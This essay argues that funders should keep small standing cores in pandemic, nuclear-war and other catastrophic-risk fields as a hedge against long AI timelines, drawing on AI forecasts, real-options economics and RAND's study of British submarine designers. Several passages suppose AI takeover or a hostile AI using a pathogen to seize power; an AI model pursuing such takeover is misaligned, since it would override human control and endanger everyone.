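# Keeping a small standing core in catastrophic-risk fields as a hedge against long AI timelines

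## The choice between closing a field and keeping a small part of it

A catastrophic-risk field consists of the people, institutions, data and working relationships devoted to one kind of large-scale disaster. Examples include pandemic preparedness, the prevention of nuclear war and the defence of the Earth against asteroids. Governments fund most of this work. A few foundations and wealthy donors fund parts that governments leave out, and some of those donors also fund AI safety research.

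Transformative AI means AI capable enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the pace of scientific progress. If it is two or three years away, a new vaccine programme or a new generation of arms-control scholars may come too late to matter. A funder who believes it is that close can still pay for pandemic preparedness in full, stop paying altogether, or keep a standing core. A standing core is the smallest group of people, records and relationships that keeps working while the field goes without full funding.

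Keeping a standing core means retaining a few of a field's key people, along with its data and contacts, while there is little demand for its work. Zeroing out a field means ending all its funding, so that its people disperse and nobody maintains its data or contacts. Some cores are warm bases, which are production or design capacities that run at a low level so that they can expand quickly. Others are reserve corps, made up of trained people with other jobs who have agreed to come when called, like the volunteer crew of a village lifeboat.

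A field shows hysteresis if it does not recover when its funding returns. Without hysteresis, the choice would be easy, because a funder could stop funding pandemic preparedness today, save the money and rebuild the field when the forecasts changed. Governments and the United Nations have had to find out how far this approach works in cases involving submarine designers, weapon production lines, a smallpox vaccine factory and a team of weapons inspectors.

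### When informed people expect transformative AI

Short timelines are the view that transformative AI will arrive within a few years, and long timelines are the view that it will take a decade or more. In March 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote a well-known book on existential risk (human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster), published a forecast for AI that could take over the world if its goals were at odds with ours, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median year for its arrival is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He gives it about a one in five chance of arriving within five years.

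A survey from February 2026 gives somewhat earlier dates. It covers 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk who attended a summit on the subject and let the organisers publish their answers. Their median year for even odds of artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2033, and for a one in four chance it was 2030. Only 22% of them gave even odds by 2030, while 73% did so by 2035. The sample probably leans early, because people who think AGI is far off seldom choose careers focused on its risks. The survey's definition of AGI had the opposite effect, since it required AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including manual ones, and several respondents said the manual jobs had made their dates later.

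Both sets of numbers predate the evidence that has moved opinion most this year. In November 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study of how fast the AI company Anthropic is improving its models. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, METR spent eleven weeks reading internal data and interviewing staff. METR estimated that since October 2025 the models' combined score on a set of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about how hard the test questions are, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. By October 2026 AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the extra speed, a figure METR labelled a guess. METR also concluded that faster growth in computing power could not explain the change, but the public version of the study omits the evidence.

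The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, revised its dates within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define such a researcher as AI so good that a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than only the world's best human researchers. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. These November figures replace the older forecast quoted in Ord's essay, in which Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the group, gave a median of 2030 for that milestone.

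Some people who accept the METR study don't go that far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Paul Christiano, a former head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, thinks an AI takeover within six to twelve months is plausible, but he stresses that the timing is highly uncertain (Häggström 2026, *Timelines are getting crazy short*).

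These forecasts have moved a lot in both directions. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* traces Kokotajlo's median from roughly 2070 in 2018 (inferred from a stated 30% chance by 2040) to 2030 in November 2020 and 2027 in December 2022. It had moved later by the time Ord quoted it. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved his date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid 2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change. The largest revision of the year followed less than three months later, prompted by a speed-up that had less than a 4% chance under even the most aggressive version of their model.

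The forecasters deserve credit for publishing every revision, which most people don't do. But a foundation that had set its pandemic budget by Kokotajlo's median would have planned for half a century in 2018 and for under five years by the end of 2022. It can revise a forecast in an afternoon, but its ability to reverse the closure of a field depends on the hysteresis, meaning how much of the loss persists after funding returns.

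### The case for putting everything into AI

The simplest argument for closing other fields is that short AI timelines leave less time for other catastrophes to happen first. If the chance of nuclear war is 0.5% a year, an illustrative figure, and transformative AI is T years away, the chance of such a war before AI arrives is 1 − (1 − 0.005)^T. This formula treats each year's risk as independent and leaves out risk after AI arrives, on the assumption that everything will then be different. The chance is 1.5% if T is 3 years (the early end of Ord's interval), 5.8% if it is 12 years (his median), and 39% if it is 100 years.

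If a funder gives even odds to AI arriving in two years or in twenty, the chance of nuclear war before AI is about 5%, and nine-tenths of that comes from the twenty-year case. Confidence in early AI therefore lowers the total risk, but almost all of the remaining risk is in cases where AI arrives late, which is when the funder would miss a field it had closed.

Other arguments for concentrating on AI are about scale. *Longtermists should work on AI* addresses people who give great weight to the distant future, and it rejects spreading resources across several plausible causes. On this view, spreading makes sense when causes are comparable or when each extra dollar in one of them achieves much less than the last. The paper argues that no other cause has upsides and downsides as large as AI's, and that the returns on AI work are so high that they stay well above those of other causes even after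 diminishing.

*Isn't the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that investors are pouring money into making AI more capable, while nobody is putting tens of billions of dollars into superviruses and private companies are not racing to build larger nuclear weapons.

Urgency also bears on the choice. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AI timelines*, puts the median for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 and urges most non-technical people in AI safety to switch to work that could bring about a pause or drastic slowdown within six to twelve months. The advice is meant for people who already work on AI, but hardly any work in pandemic preparedness or nuclear policy would meet such a strict standard.

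Work on other catastrophic risks could still be worthwhile even if superintelligent AI is coming. People often argue that such work is wasted either way, because if AI goes well it will cure the diseases and calm the rivalries, and if it goes badly nobody will be left to worry about them. But even a benevolent superintelligence would have to deal with treaties, factories and voters, all of which take time. The argument also leaves out the years before AI arrives, however many those turn out to be.

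I find these arguments persuasive about where most of the next hundred million dollars should go.

The arguments for concentrating on AI are persuasive about where most of a large budget should go, but weaker about the last few per cent. Diminishing returns suggest that those last dollars would do more as the first funding in a field that would otherwise have none than as an addition to a well-funded AI portfolio.

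### Planning for the whole spread of dates

Ord advises planning for the whole distribution of AI timelines instead of arguing over whether they are short or long. Experts disagree too much, he argues, for anyone to hold a narrow range of dates with confidence. Acting on the single most likely date forgoes the chance to prepare for an early arrival or to use the extra time a late one would give. He urges governments, civil society and academics to hedge more against AI coming early. He thinks the professionals who already work on AI do this enough, and may have gone from hedging against early arrival to betting on it. He wants them to put more into projects that take five years or longer to produce results, and his first example is founding and nurturing a research field.

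Ord is writing about the portfolio of work on AI, and he does not apply his reasoning to pandemics or nuclear war in that essay. A government could even read his advice as a reason to move money out of other fields, since he wants governments to lean towards early arrival. Still, the extension to other fields is natural. If a field takes years to found, it probably takes years to found again, so a funder who takes the later dates seriously has a reason to avoid having to rebuild it.

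Mowshowitz reaches a similar conclusion from much shorter timelines. He writes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, and also if it assumes the crucial events happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they take longer. He too is writing about plans for AI, but closing every other field is a very clear case of a plan without a fallback.

Long timelines could also come about by choice. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk from AI very small would take many years of slowdown, and calls for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible. If this happens, the world will spend those years exposed to pandemics and nuclear war. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) explains that delay gives people more time to make superintelligence safe but postpones the help it could give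 against most other dangers. So a donor who closes a biosecurity programme because AI is imminent, while funding advocacy for a long pause, is trying to bring about the years in which that programme would be needed.

A crash in the value of AI companies could also leave donors with less money for a core. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely it is that the leading AI companies will lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter passed on a 10% estimate from the AI model Claude and would have guessed higher, if anything. Chen suspects that several of the main AI safety donors have much of their wealth tied to AI. Another commenter wondered whether this matters for AI safety, since money might be worth much less to that field after a crash. It does matter for the other fields, because a crash would probably mean that transformative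 AI was further off than investors had thought. Pandemics and nuclear war would then regain their importance just as the donors had least to spend. This is a reason to set a core's money aside early and keep it out of AI shares.

### Whether effort counts for more if AI comes soon

A funder might accept all of this and still favour short timelines because they think effort achieves more there. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note by Mia Taylor and William MacAskill, examines that claim for spending on AI. They estimate each scenario's leverage, meaning the expected impact of a given effort if the scenario comes true, but not its probability. In their scenarios, AI fully automates its own research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

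Taylor and MacAskill of Forethought argue that work can help in two ways. It can lower the risk of an AI takeover, and its value is then the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. It can also improve that future, and its value is then the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding takeover. The usual case for prioritizing short timelines rests only on the reduction in risk: takeover is more likely if AI comes soon, and fewer people are working on it now than will be later. Taylor and MacAskill also consider how good the future would be without a takeover. They estimate that such a future is worth 30–50% more if AI arrives around 2035 than if it arrives by 2027, mainly because a very early arrival makes an extreme concentration of power more likely. They also estimate that it is worth 55–90% more if AI arrives around 2035 than in the 2045 scenario,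 where they expect authoritarian governments to have more influence.

Which timeline to focus on depends on what a person can contribute. Someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would need to cut it by up to one and a half points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good. Taylor and MacAskill think experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start at once may well have that much more effect in the 2027 scenario. Funders probably do not, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in a year or two, so they should focus on scenarios nearer 2035. Work to improve the future in ways other than preventing takeover has the most leverage if timelines are ten years or longer.

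The note's argument is about leverage and predates the November forecasts. A funder that now puts most of its probability on arrival in 2027 could accept all the note's numbers and still spend most of its money on that case. But the note is a useful corrective to the habit, especially among donors, of treating early arrival as the only case worth funding.

Taylor and MacAskill's estimates also give some reason not to fund the other fields generously. They expect longer timelines to bring more catastrophic risk, because early AI may make engineered pandemics easier and the run-up to superintelligence may make war between great powers more likely, but the effect in their appendix is small. Provided the world avoids AI takeover and an extreme concentration of power, Taylor puts the chance of avoiding other catastrophes over the next century at 97% in the 2027 scenario and 95% in the 2045 one.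 MacAskill's figures are 98.5% and 95.5%, and he remarks that they make little difference to the total. A difference of two or three percentage points still matters a lot for disasters on that scale, and the estimates don't separately account for funders closing the fields that keep these risks down.

Forethought also observes that work aimed at short timelines builds a research community that can turn to other problems if AI takes longer. This applies best to AI safety, where it is reassuring, but it doesn't extend to pandemics, since few AI researchers would know how to run a disease-surveillance network.

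### Cotra's case for moving people into biosecurity

Someone can also expect AI soon, rank its risk far above every other, and still want more people working elsewhere. In *Ajeya's Quick takes*, Ajeya Cotra (2025) put the existential risk from AI at about 20–30% and the risk from biology at about 1–3%. She still bet that some generalists, people good at operations, writing and getting things done, should move from AI safety to biosecurity. Her reason was that far fewer people work on biosecurity, and the field has plenty of straightforward work to do, such as detecting pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing ways to sterilise air and surfaces. Such work is much harder to find in AI, especially outside technical research.

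Cotra partly deferred to a biosecurity colleague's estimate of the biological risk, which already allowed for short timelines. The estimate included the risk of people using AI to make worse weapons, but not the risk of a hostile AI using a pathogen to seize power, though the same defences might help against that too. Her critics questioned the estimate. One wrote that nobody had been able to describe a plausible route from biology to extinction. The reply was mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things, against which existing defences might fail.

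*AIxBio looks pretty bad and it would be great to see more people work on it* makes much the same case and suggests that status may have played a part, because AI is the new frontier and working on it is good for a career. It says biosecurity has a clear plan and available funding but lacks entrepreneurial people who can take on and run a large project. It recommends only that the next three to five such people who are undecided choose biology.

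If people are scarcer than money, a funder cannot count on rebuilding a field later by funding it again, because the people it needs will have taken other jobs. But Cotra's argument is for expanding a field that has useful work ready to start. Nuclear-risk research, which lost a major private funder when the MacArthur Foundation withdrew, may be just as neglected without having such a clear list of things to do. The case for keeping a core in a field like that must rest mostly on how useful the core would be if the funder needed it later.

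## How to value a standing core as an option

A standing core gives its funder what economists call a real option, which they have studied mostly in ships, mines and factories. *Real options theory in strategic management*, a review of the subject, defines an option as the right to take a specified future action at a specified cost. The funder pays a carrying cost each year to keep the core, and can choose later to rebuild the field sooner and for less money than by starting from nothing. The rebuild cost and rebuild time are the money and years needed to return the field to full strength.

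### When to open and when to close

In 1989 the economist Avinash Dixit published a model of a firm that can switch between producing and standing idle. The firm pays k to start, w a year to run and l to stop, and the interest rate is ρ (rho). The price of its product, P, changes by a random percentage each year and has no tendency to return to earlier levels.

Suppose the price P never changes. An idle firm should then start if P is above w + ρk, because the price has to cover the running cost w and the interest ρk on the money spent on starting. A firm that is already producing should stop only if P is below w − ρl. Closing costs l, which would otherwise earn ρl a year, so a yearly loss smaller than ρl is cheaper than closing.

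When the price moves at random, the firm should wait longer before starting or stopping production. An idle firm that starts as soon as P passes w + ρk gains almost nothing if the price stays put, and it has wasted k if the price then drops. Waiting costs it a little profit but protects it from that loss. A producing firm has a similar reason to tolerate losses, since it would have to pay k again if it closed and the price recovered. The entry trigger therefore lies above w + ρk and the exit trigger below w − ρl. At any price between the two triggers, an idle firm should stay idle and a producing firm should keep producing.

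To find the triggers, Dixit compared the value of a producing firm with the value of an idle one. If the price has no upward or downward trend, the difference between them is

P/ρ − w/ρ + b·P^(−α) − a·P^β

The first two terms are the value of producing forever. The term with b is the value of being able to stop, which is greatest when the price is low. The term with a is the value of being able to start, which a producing firm has already used up. The interest rate and the volatility of the price determine α and β. The whole difference must equal k at the entry trigger and −l at the exit trigger. Its slope must also be zero at both triggers, since otherwise the firm could gain by moving one of them slightly. These four equations fix the two triggers and the constants a and b. Sødal (2001), in *Entry, Exit and Scrapping Decisions with Investment Lags*, gets the same answer by writing the firm's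 expected value as a function of the two triggers and maximizing it.

In Dixit's main numerical example, a firm pays 4 to start, 1 a year to run, and nothing to stop. The interest rate is 2.5%, and the price has no trend and a volatility of 10% a year. With a fixed price, the firm would start at 1.10 and stop at 1.00. With a random price, it should start at about 1.47 and stop at about 0.77, so it should keep going until its annual loss reaches 23% of its running cost.

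Even small starting costs have a large effect. Sødal calculates that a firm that pays only 1 to start, with everything else the same, should start at 1.24 and stop at 0.83. Cutting the starting cost by three-quarters therefore moves the stopping point only from 23% below the running cost to 17% below. If the firm needs six years to get going, the stopping point falls from 0.83 to 0.79, and at a volatility of 20% it falls from 0.75 to 0.67. It falls because a firm that would have to wait six years to produce again has more reason to keep operating through losses.

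Dixit remarked that university posts pose the same problem. A department that gives up a post in an unfashionable subject saves a salary, but if students return to the subject, it has to win the post back and find someone to fill it.

The model applies fairly well to a catastrophic-risk field. P is the value to the funder of a year of the field's work, w is the yearly grants, k is the cost of rebuilding the field, and l is the cost of closing it, such as severance pay. The price fits worst, because nobody quotes one for a year of nuclear-risk research and a funder's private estimate can jump after a single AI forecast, whereas the price in Dixit's model changes gradually.

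Dixit's firm also has only two states, open and closed. If a funder thinks early AI has cut the value of a field's work to a tenth of its cost, every trigger in these examples would close the field. The model gives a reason to delay cutting a field whose work is worth slightly less than it costs. To justify keeping a core when the work is worth far less than it costs, the model would need a state between open and closed.

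### Mothballing

Shipowners have such a state, called lay-up. When freight rates fall, they can seal a ship's equipment, leave a few watchkeepers on board and wait for better rates. Alizadeh, Strandenes and Thanopoulou (2017) review the main models of this decision in *Capacity adjustment decisions in the service industry under stochastic revenue*.

Jan Mossin's 1968 model has one revenue level at which the owner lays the ship up and a higher one at which the owner brings it back. The midpoint between them equals the yearly saving from lay-up, which is the running cost minus the cost of looking after the idle ship. The gap between the two levels grows with the cube root of the combined cost of laying up and restarting, so making the switch eight times as expensive only doubles the gap. As in Dixit's model, even a modest switching cost makes an owner hesitate for a long time.

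In 1988 Dixit modelled the choice between producing and standing idle together with the choices to build and to scrap, and in 1994 he and Robert Pindyck applied that model to shipping. The shipowner has four revenue triggers, which from highest to lowest are for building a ship, restarting it, laying it up and scrapping it. Sødal points out that the triggers for laying up and restarting do not depend on what it costs to build or scrap a ship. So a funder deciding whether to shrink a field to a core should look at what shrinking saves and what growing back from the core would cost. The cost of rebuilding the field from nothing matters when the funder decides whether to close the core as well.

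In this model, a high restart cost makes the owner slower to lay the ship up but quicker to scrap it once it is laid up. The same should hold for a field. If its core would need years of recruiting to expand, the funder should hesitate to cut the field down to that core, but should not keep the core for long after doing so.

In *Oversupply of Offshore Drilling Rigs and Optimal Strategy*, Martin and Brandão apply Dixit and Pindyck's model to drillships, which drill for oil in deep water. A large drillship earned about $620,000 a day at the end of 2012 and $200,000 at the end of 2016. By December 2018, owners had laid up 52 of the world's 109 drillships. By Martin and Brandão's approximate figures, a drillship costs $45.6 million a year to operate and $5.5 million a year laid up, or 12% as much. Restarting it costs $60 million, compared with $346.5 million for a new one, and scrapping it brings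 in about $31 million. They conclude that rates were too low to justify building or restarting a drillship, but that owners were right to keep the idle ones.

At 5% interest, paying $5.5 million a year forever has a present value of about $110 million, while restarting an old drillship instead of buying a new one saves $286.5 million. An owner who expects the market to recover within a few years can easily afford to wait.

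Drillships can also be mothballed to different degrees. Owners had "warm-stacked" 34 of the 52, which usually means keeping part of the crew, and "cold-stacked" the other 18, with no crew. A field could likewise keep a few of its scientists or only its archive. Some shipowners keep sailing even when a simple cost comparison favors laying up their ships. Alizadeh and colleagues note that a company with sound finances may accept a loss to keep its best customers. A field's contacts in governments may be as hard to win back as those customers.

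Unlike a laid-up ship, which earns nothing, two or three pandemic specialists can still answer questions from ministers, review other people's plans and teach. The value of that work reduces the core's net carrying cost.

Mothballing is not always the best choice, even when it is cheap. In Dixit and Pindyck's model, an owner who faces very steady freight rates should scrap an unprofitable ship at once, because a recovery large enough to repay the upkeep is too unlikely. *Hysteresis due to irreversible exit* (Guerra, Kort and colleagues, 2018) finds that mothballing is best only if both the uncertainty and the trend of the price are large enough. It also describes an odd case in which a firm does better to keep running at a loss when the price is just above the point where it should close for good. The firm waits to see whether the price falls, in which case it closes, or rises, in which case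 it mothballs because a recovery is then likely enough to justify paying for upkeep. *An Investment Model with Switching Costs and the Option to Abandon* (2016), which also allows permanent closure, finds that the best policy can take eight forms, depending on the costs and the behaviour of the price.

A funder who is sure that AI will arrive by 2028 and make a field permanently pointless has no reason to keep a core, because they have almost no doubt that the field's work will lose value. Keeping a core makes sense only if there is real doubt about when AI will arrive or what it will do to the risk. Forecasts that move by years at a time are good evidence for that doubt.

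### What the funder expects to learn

Environmental economists came to a similar idea by thinking about wilderness. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered land that its owner could develop now or later but could not restore afterwards. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a ring road around Paris whose route threatened public forests, and proved that planners who replace an uncertain quantity with its average make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are risk-neutral. A funder who plans around a single AI timeline instead of the full range of possible ones makes much the same mistake.

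The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on how to include this idea in cost-benefit analysis, uses the example of a forest that may hold something valuable, such as useful genetic information. Nobody knows whether it does in the first of two periods. If it does, preserving the forest in both periods is worth 320, and preserving it at first and clearing it later is worth 140. If it doesn't, preserving it in both periods is worth 60, and clearing it later is still worth 140. An owner who preserves the forest at first and decides its future after finding out gets 80 more, if it holds nothing valuable, than one who committed at the start to preserving it in both periods.

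Quasi-option value is Arrow and Fisher's term for the extra value that comes from learning before the decision. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives an exact definition: the value of preserving the forest to someone who can postpone the decision and expects to learn before the second period, minus its value to someone who can also postpone but expects to learn nothing. The difference is never negative, because a person can always ignore what they learn, and it is zero if nothing they might learn would change the decision. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, likewise stresses that the option to postpone an investment has value in these models only because the investor will know more later.

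Closing a field is like clearing the forest, except that a funder can sometimes pay to reverse it. Keeping a core leaves the decision open, and the quasi-option value of doing so depends on whether the funder will learn anything useful while the core exists. The funder will almost certainly learn something useful about AI timelines, because by the end of 2028 it will know whether the forecasts for 2027 and 2028 came true.

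Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, add that it matters how the knowledge arrives. The prospect of learning more is a reason to wait if the knowledge will come without development, but a reason to develop something if only development can produce it. Their example is oil off California, where a company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough to sell. News about AI arrives whether or not a funder closes its pandemic programme. But a funder can hardly learn how well a field would recover from closure without closing it, though it can at least study what happened when others closed something.

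Fisher and Hanemann say that quasi-option value corrects an analysis that left out the chance to learn. An analysis done properly already includes it, so a foundation that works out the benefits of a core in full and then adds a premium for "option value" counts the same thing twice. The correction may also be small. The OECD chapter describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. According to the chapter, there are too few other studies to say whether this is generally true.

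### A rule for two outcomes

A funder doesn't need the full models to make a first estimate. Suppose that after some years the funder will either want the field back at full strength or not want it at all. It should keep the core if

carrying cost < q × discount factor × (rebuild cost saved + years saved × yearly value of the full field)

Here q is the chance that the funder will want the field again. The carrying cost is the present value of everything the funder spends on the core during the wait, and the discount factor converts a benefit at the end of the wait into its present value. "Saved" means saved relative to rebuilding from nothing. The yearly value of the full field has to be net of the grants that would support it, because a funder without the field doesn't spend that money.

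Take an invented field whose core costs $5 million a year for 8 years, with interest at 5%. The present value of the eight payments is $32.3 million. Having the core will save $40 million of rebuild cost and bring the field back 4 years sooner, and each of those years is worth $30 million. That makes $160 million at the end of the wait, or $108.3 million today, so the benefit of the core is $108.3 million × q. The core pays if q is above 32.3/108.3, or about 30%. (The rule counts the four years as if they all fell at the end of the wait. Discounting them one by one would raise the threshold to about 33%.)

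If the core's work, such as advice or teaching, repays 40% of its cost, the net carrying cost is $19.4 million and the threshold drops to about 18%. If the core saves one year instead of four, the threshold rises to about 68%.

Time matters far more than money in this example. If the core saved the $40 million but no time, it would not be worth funding even if the funder were certain to want the field again. A funder who banked the same $5 million a year would have almost $48 million after eight years, more than the extra rebuild cost. Keeping people can be better than saving for their replacements because a funder can't buy back the years. Anyone proposing a core can therefore be asked to show how many years sooner it would get the field working again.

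The length of the wait matters nearly as much. The threshold is 10% if the funder wants the field back after 3 years, and 67% if it wants it back after 15. If the wait is 20 years or more, the core costs more than it can return. A core is therefore a hedge against AI taking somewhat longer than expected, but on these numbers it is a poor hedge against AI taking until mid-century, unless its own work covers much of its cost.

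The rule also includes all eight years of payments, whatever the funder learns along the way. Suppose that whenever the funder turns out not to want the field, it finds this out after three years and stops paying. The expected carrying cost is then $32.3 million × q + $13.6 million × (1 − q), and the threshold falls from 30% to about 15%. The lower threshold applies only if the funder is willing to close the core when the news is bad, so a foundation that never closes anything should use 30%.

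The $30 million a year is the hardest number to estimate, and it can outweigh the others. A field that lowered the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by three in 100,000 would prevent $30 million of expected damage a year. A benefit of $300 million a year, net of grants, would lower the threshold to about 4%. But a funder who believed the higher figure should ask why it was cutting the field at all. The usual answer would be that the work takes years to produce results and AI will arrive first. That answer applies much more to some work, such as designing new vaccines, than to other work, such as watching for outbreaks.

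### Whether the word "option" does any work

Any field can describe itself as an option, because nobody can rule out that the world will want it one day. Adner and Levinthal (2004) raise this problem about companies in *What Is Not a Real Option*, arguing that a series of investments is not a real option merely because each one leads to the next. As a company explores, it keeps finding new things it might do, and the decision to give up becomes less structured. A manager can always say that success is one more grant or market away. Organisations can set stricter rules for giving up, but they may then fail to use what they discover.

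The objection is right that the label alone can't rank fields, but a funder can rank them using the numbers in the rule. If the carrying cost, wait and rebuild cost are the same, the threshold is 30% for a field where a core saves four years and 68% for a field where it saves only one. A funder with money for one core can compare each field's benefit, multiplied by that field's q, with its carrying cost.

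A funder can also write down in advance what would make it expand the core, how much the expansion would cost, and what date or news would lead it to stop funding the core. For a pandemic core, the reason to expand might be that AI has failed to automate most laboratory research by 2030. A small grant without any such terms may still be a good one, but option theory adds nothing to the case for it.

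The people who know most about how long a field would take to rebuild have an incentive to overstate the time, because their salaries depend on the answer. A funder should want evidence from past attempts to reopen fields that had been closed.

### Money for AI instead

Another objection is that the same money would do more good in AI safety. In August 2026, a commenter on the forum post *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are* found it strange to move sharply towards short timelines without reconsidering whether to keep making grants outside AI. One could likewise ask whether each dollar of a core's budget should go to AI safety instead.

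If a dollar spent on AI safety today does as much good as m dollars of the benefits in the example, the funder should multiply the carrying cost by m, which raises the threshold in the same proportion. For m = 2, the threshold is about 60%. Above about m = 3.4, the core is not worth its cost even if the funder is certain to want the field again. Many people who work on AI risk would put m far higher for the first dollars spent on AI safety, though diminishing returns could make it much lower for the last ones.

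Both sides of the comparison also have to use the same scale. If someone values AI safety for the sake of all future generations, and a pandemic could permanently damage civilisation, they have to count the benefit to those generations when valuing a pandemic core, not just the hospital bills it would prevent. This raises the estimated value of a core in fields that deal with the worst disasters, but does little for other fields.

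A standing core has little leverage, in Forethought's sense, if AI comes early, because the funder then pays for something it never uses. AI safety work can be useful whether AI comes early or late, so to compensate, a core has to be much more useful than extra AI safety money when AI comes late. I think it often could be if it costs a few million dollars and the field would otherwise disappear, but I doubt it would be at tens of millions a year.

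### If AI makes rebuilding cheap

The most serious objection is that AI may make cores unnecessary. A funder who wants a field back in 2034 might have AI systems that can read its whole literature, reconstruct its models and train newcomers in weeks. The forum post about grantmakers describes how dramatically the range of ordinary office work that AI can do grew over ten months. If AI reduced both the savings on rebuilding and the years saved to a quarter of their original values, the hypothetical core would save $10 million and one year. Its benefit would be worth at most $27.1 million, less than its carrying cost.

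But a funder will want the field back mostly in worlds where AI has advanced less than expected. If AI can rebuild a field in a month, transformative AI has probably arrived or is about to, and the funder is much less likely to want the old field. The numbers in the rule therefore have to be estimates for the worlds in which the funder would use the option, rather than averages over all worlds.

Using the average saving across all cases can greatly understate the core's value. Suppose there is a 70% chance of fast progress, in which case the funder won't want the field, and a core would save only $5 million even if the funder did rebuild it. There is a 30% chance of slow progress, in which case the funder will want the field and the core saves $160 million, as before. The average saving is $51.5 million. A funder who multiplies that by q = 30% and discounts it gets a benefit of about $10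 million, and closes the core. With the correct figure of $160 million, the benefit is $32.5 million, which just covers the carrying cost. The first calculation is wrong because the average already includes the worlds where nobody would rebuild, so multiplying by q adjusts for them twice.

This reply has limits. AI could make a risk worse before it makes the experts unnecessary, for example by helping someone design a pathogen. The funder would then want the field even if progress were fast, though AI might also do much of the rebuilding. If progress is slow compared with the forecasts, a funder rebuilding a field in 2034 will still have AI at least as good as today's, unless people lose or ban existing systems. That AI will save some of the time that earlier rebuilders spent on reading, drafting and calculation, but it will do less to speed up security clearances, factory inspections or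 winning a foreign ministry's trust. Rebuild times from before capable AI are therefore best treated as an upper limit, and fields where most of the delay came from finding people and getting permission will come closest to it.

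## Submarine designers in Britain and the United States

Nuclear submarine design is one of the few fields in which anyone has tried to calculate how small a core can be. A navy may order a new class only once in a decade or more, and each class needs hundreds or thousands of designers for a few years. They have to fit a reactor, a crew and a lot of machinery into a hull that can withstand deep water and makes very little noise, and few other employers need some of the skills this takes.

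*The United Kingdom's Nuclear Submarine Industrial Base* (2005), a study by the American research organisation RAND for Britain's Ministry of Defence, estimated the smallest workable core of submarine designers. RAND's study for the US Navy, *Sustaining U.S. Nuclear Submarine Design Capabilities* (2007), was more mathematical.

### The gap before the Astute class

Britain designs and builds all its nuclear submarines at one shipyard, in Barrow-in-Furness in north-west England. For decades the navy accepted the first boat of a new class every eight to ten years. An attack submarine, which hunts ships and other submarines, took about ten years to design and build, and a missile submarine, which carries nuclear weapons, took about fifteen. Work on each class therefore began before the previous one was finished, so designers could move straight from one to the next.

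The interval then jumped to 16 years, between the first Vanguard-class missile submarine, which entered service in 1993, and the first Astute-class attack submarine, which the navy in 2005 expected to enter service in 2009. The gap in design work lasted only a few years. RAND places it between the end of the Vanguard programme in the late 1980s and the start of the Astute programme in 1992.

The designers scattered within a few years. According to RAND, when there is a gap between design projects, a shipyard moves some of its designers to other ships, keeps some on without a project to charge their time to, and loses the rest. Electrical engineers, mechanical engineers and draughtsmen (who turn designs into working drawings) easily find jobs in other industries. RAND treats their loss as permanent once they have committed to new careers.

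Replacing them was hard. Engineers looking for work saw an industry with a limited future, in a remote town with few other jobs for people like them. The few who can lead the design of a whole submarine need 10 to 15 years to learn how. This is a clear case of hysteresis, because many of the people did not return when the Astute contract restored funding.

The Ministry of Defence also let its design staff shrink from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s. It had done much of the early design work on every class up to the Vanguard, but it wanted private industry to take over. The shipyard therefore took on new responsibilities just when both it and the ministry were short of experienced people.

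By 2005 the Astute programme was three years late and almost $2 billion over its original budget. At one point the builders had to stop work until the designers produced usable drawings. RAND calculates that design costs grew by 112% and design time by 84%.

It is much less clear how much of this the gap caused. RAND lists the gap as one of several possible causes, including frequent changes of management at the shipyard, which changed owners in 1995 and 1999. RAND warns that it would be difficult to separate the gap's effect from that of the other causes.

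Astute is good evidence that specialists leave quickly and seldom return, but the American record is another reason to treat it as weak evidence of how much harm their departure does. The US Navy designed its Seawolf-class attack submarines during a long, unbroken run of overlapping projects, but the design's cost still grew by 212% and its duration by 107%. A navy can evidently have a disastrous design programme without losing its designers first. For the next class, the Virginia, cost and duration each grew by only 12%.

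### A core of about 200

By 2005 Barrow was approaching another gap in design work. The Astute design was nearly finished, the government had not decided whether to build anything after it, and the number of designers was falling towards 200.

RAND interviewed people who had worked on earlier British submarines and staff at Barrow and the two American shipyards that design nuclear submarines, and compared their answers with records of past programmes. It first estimated that the full design team for a new missile submarine would grow to about 750 people by the sixth year, stay at that size for about two years and then shrink to the 100 to 150 engineers who support construction. The whole design would take about 6,300 person-years over 15 years.

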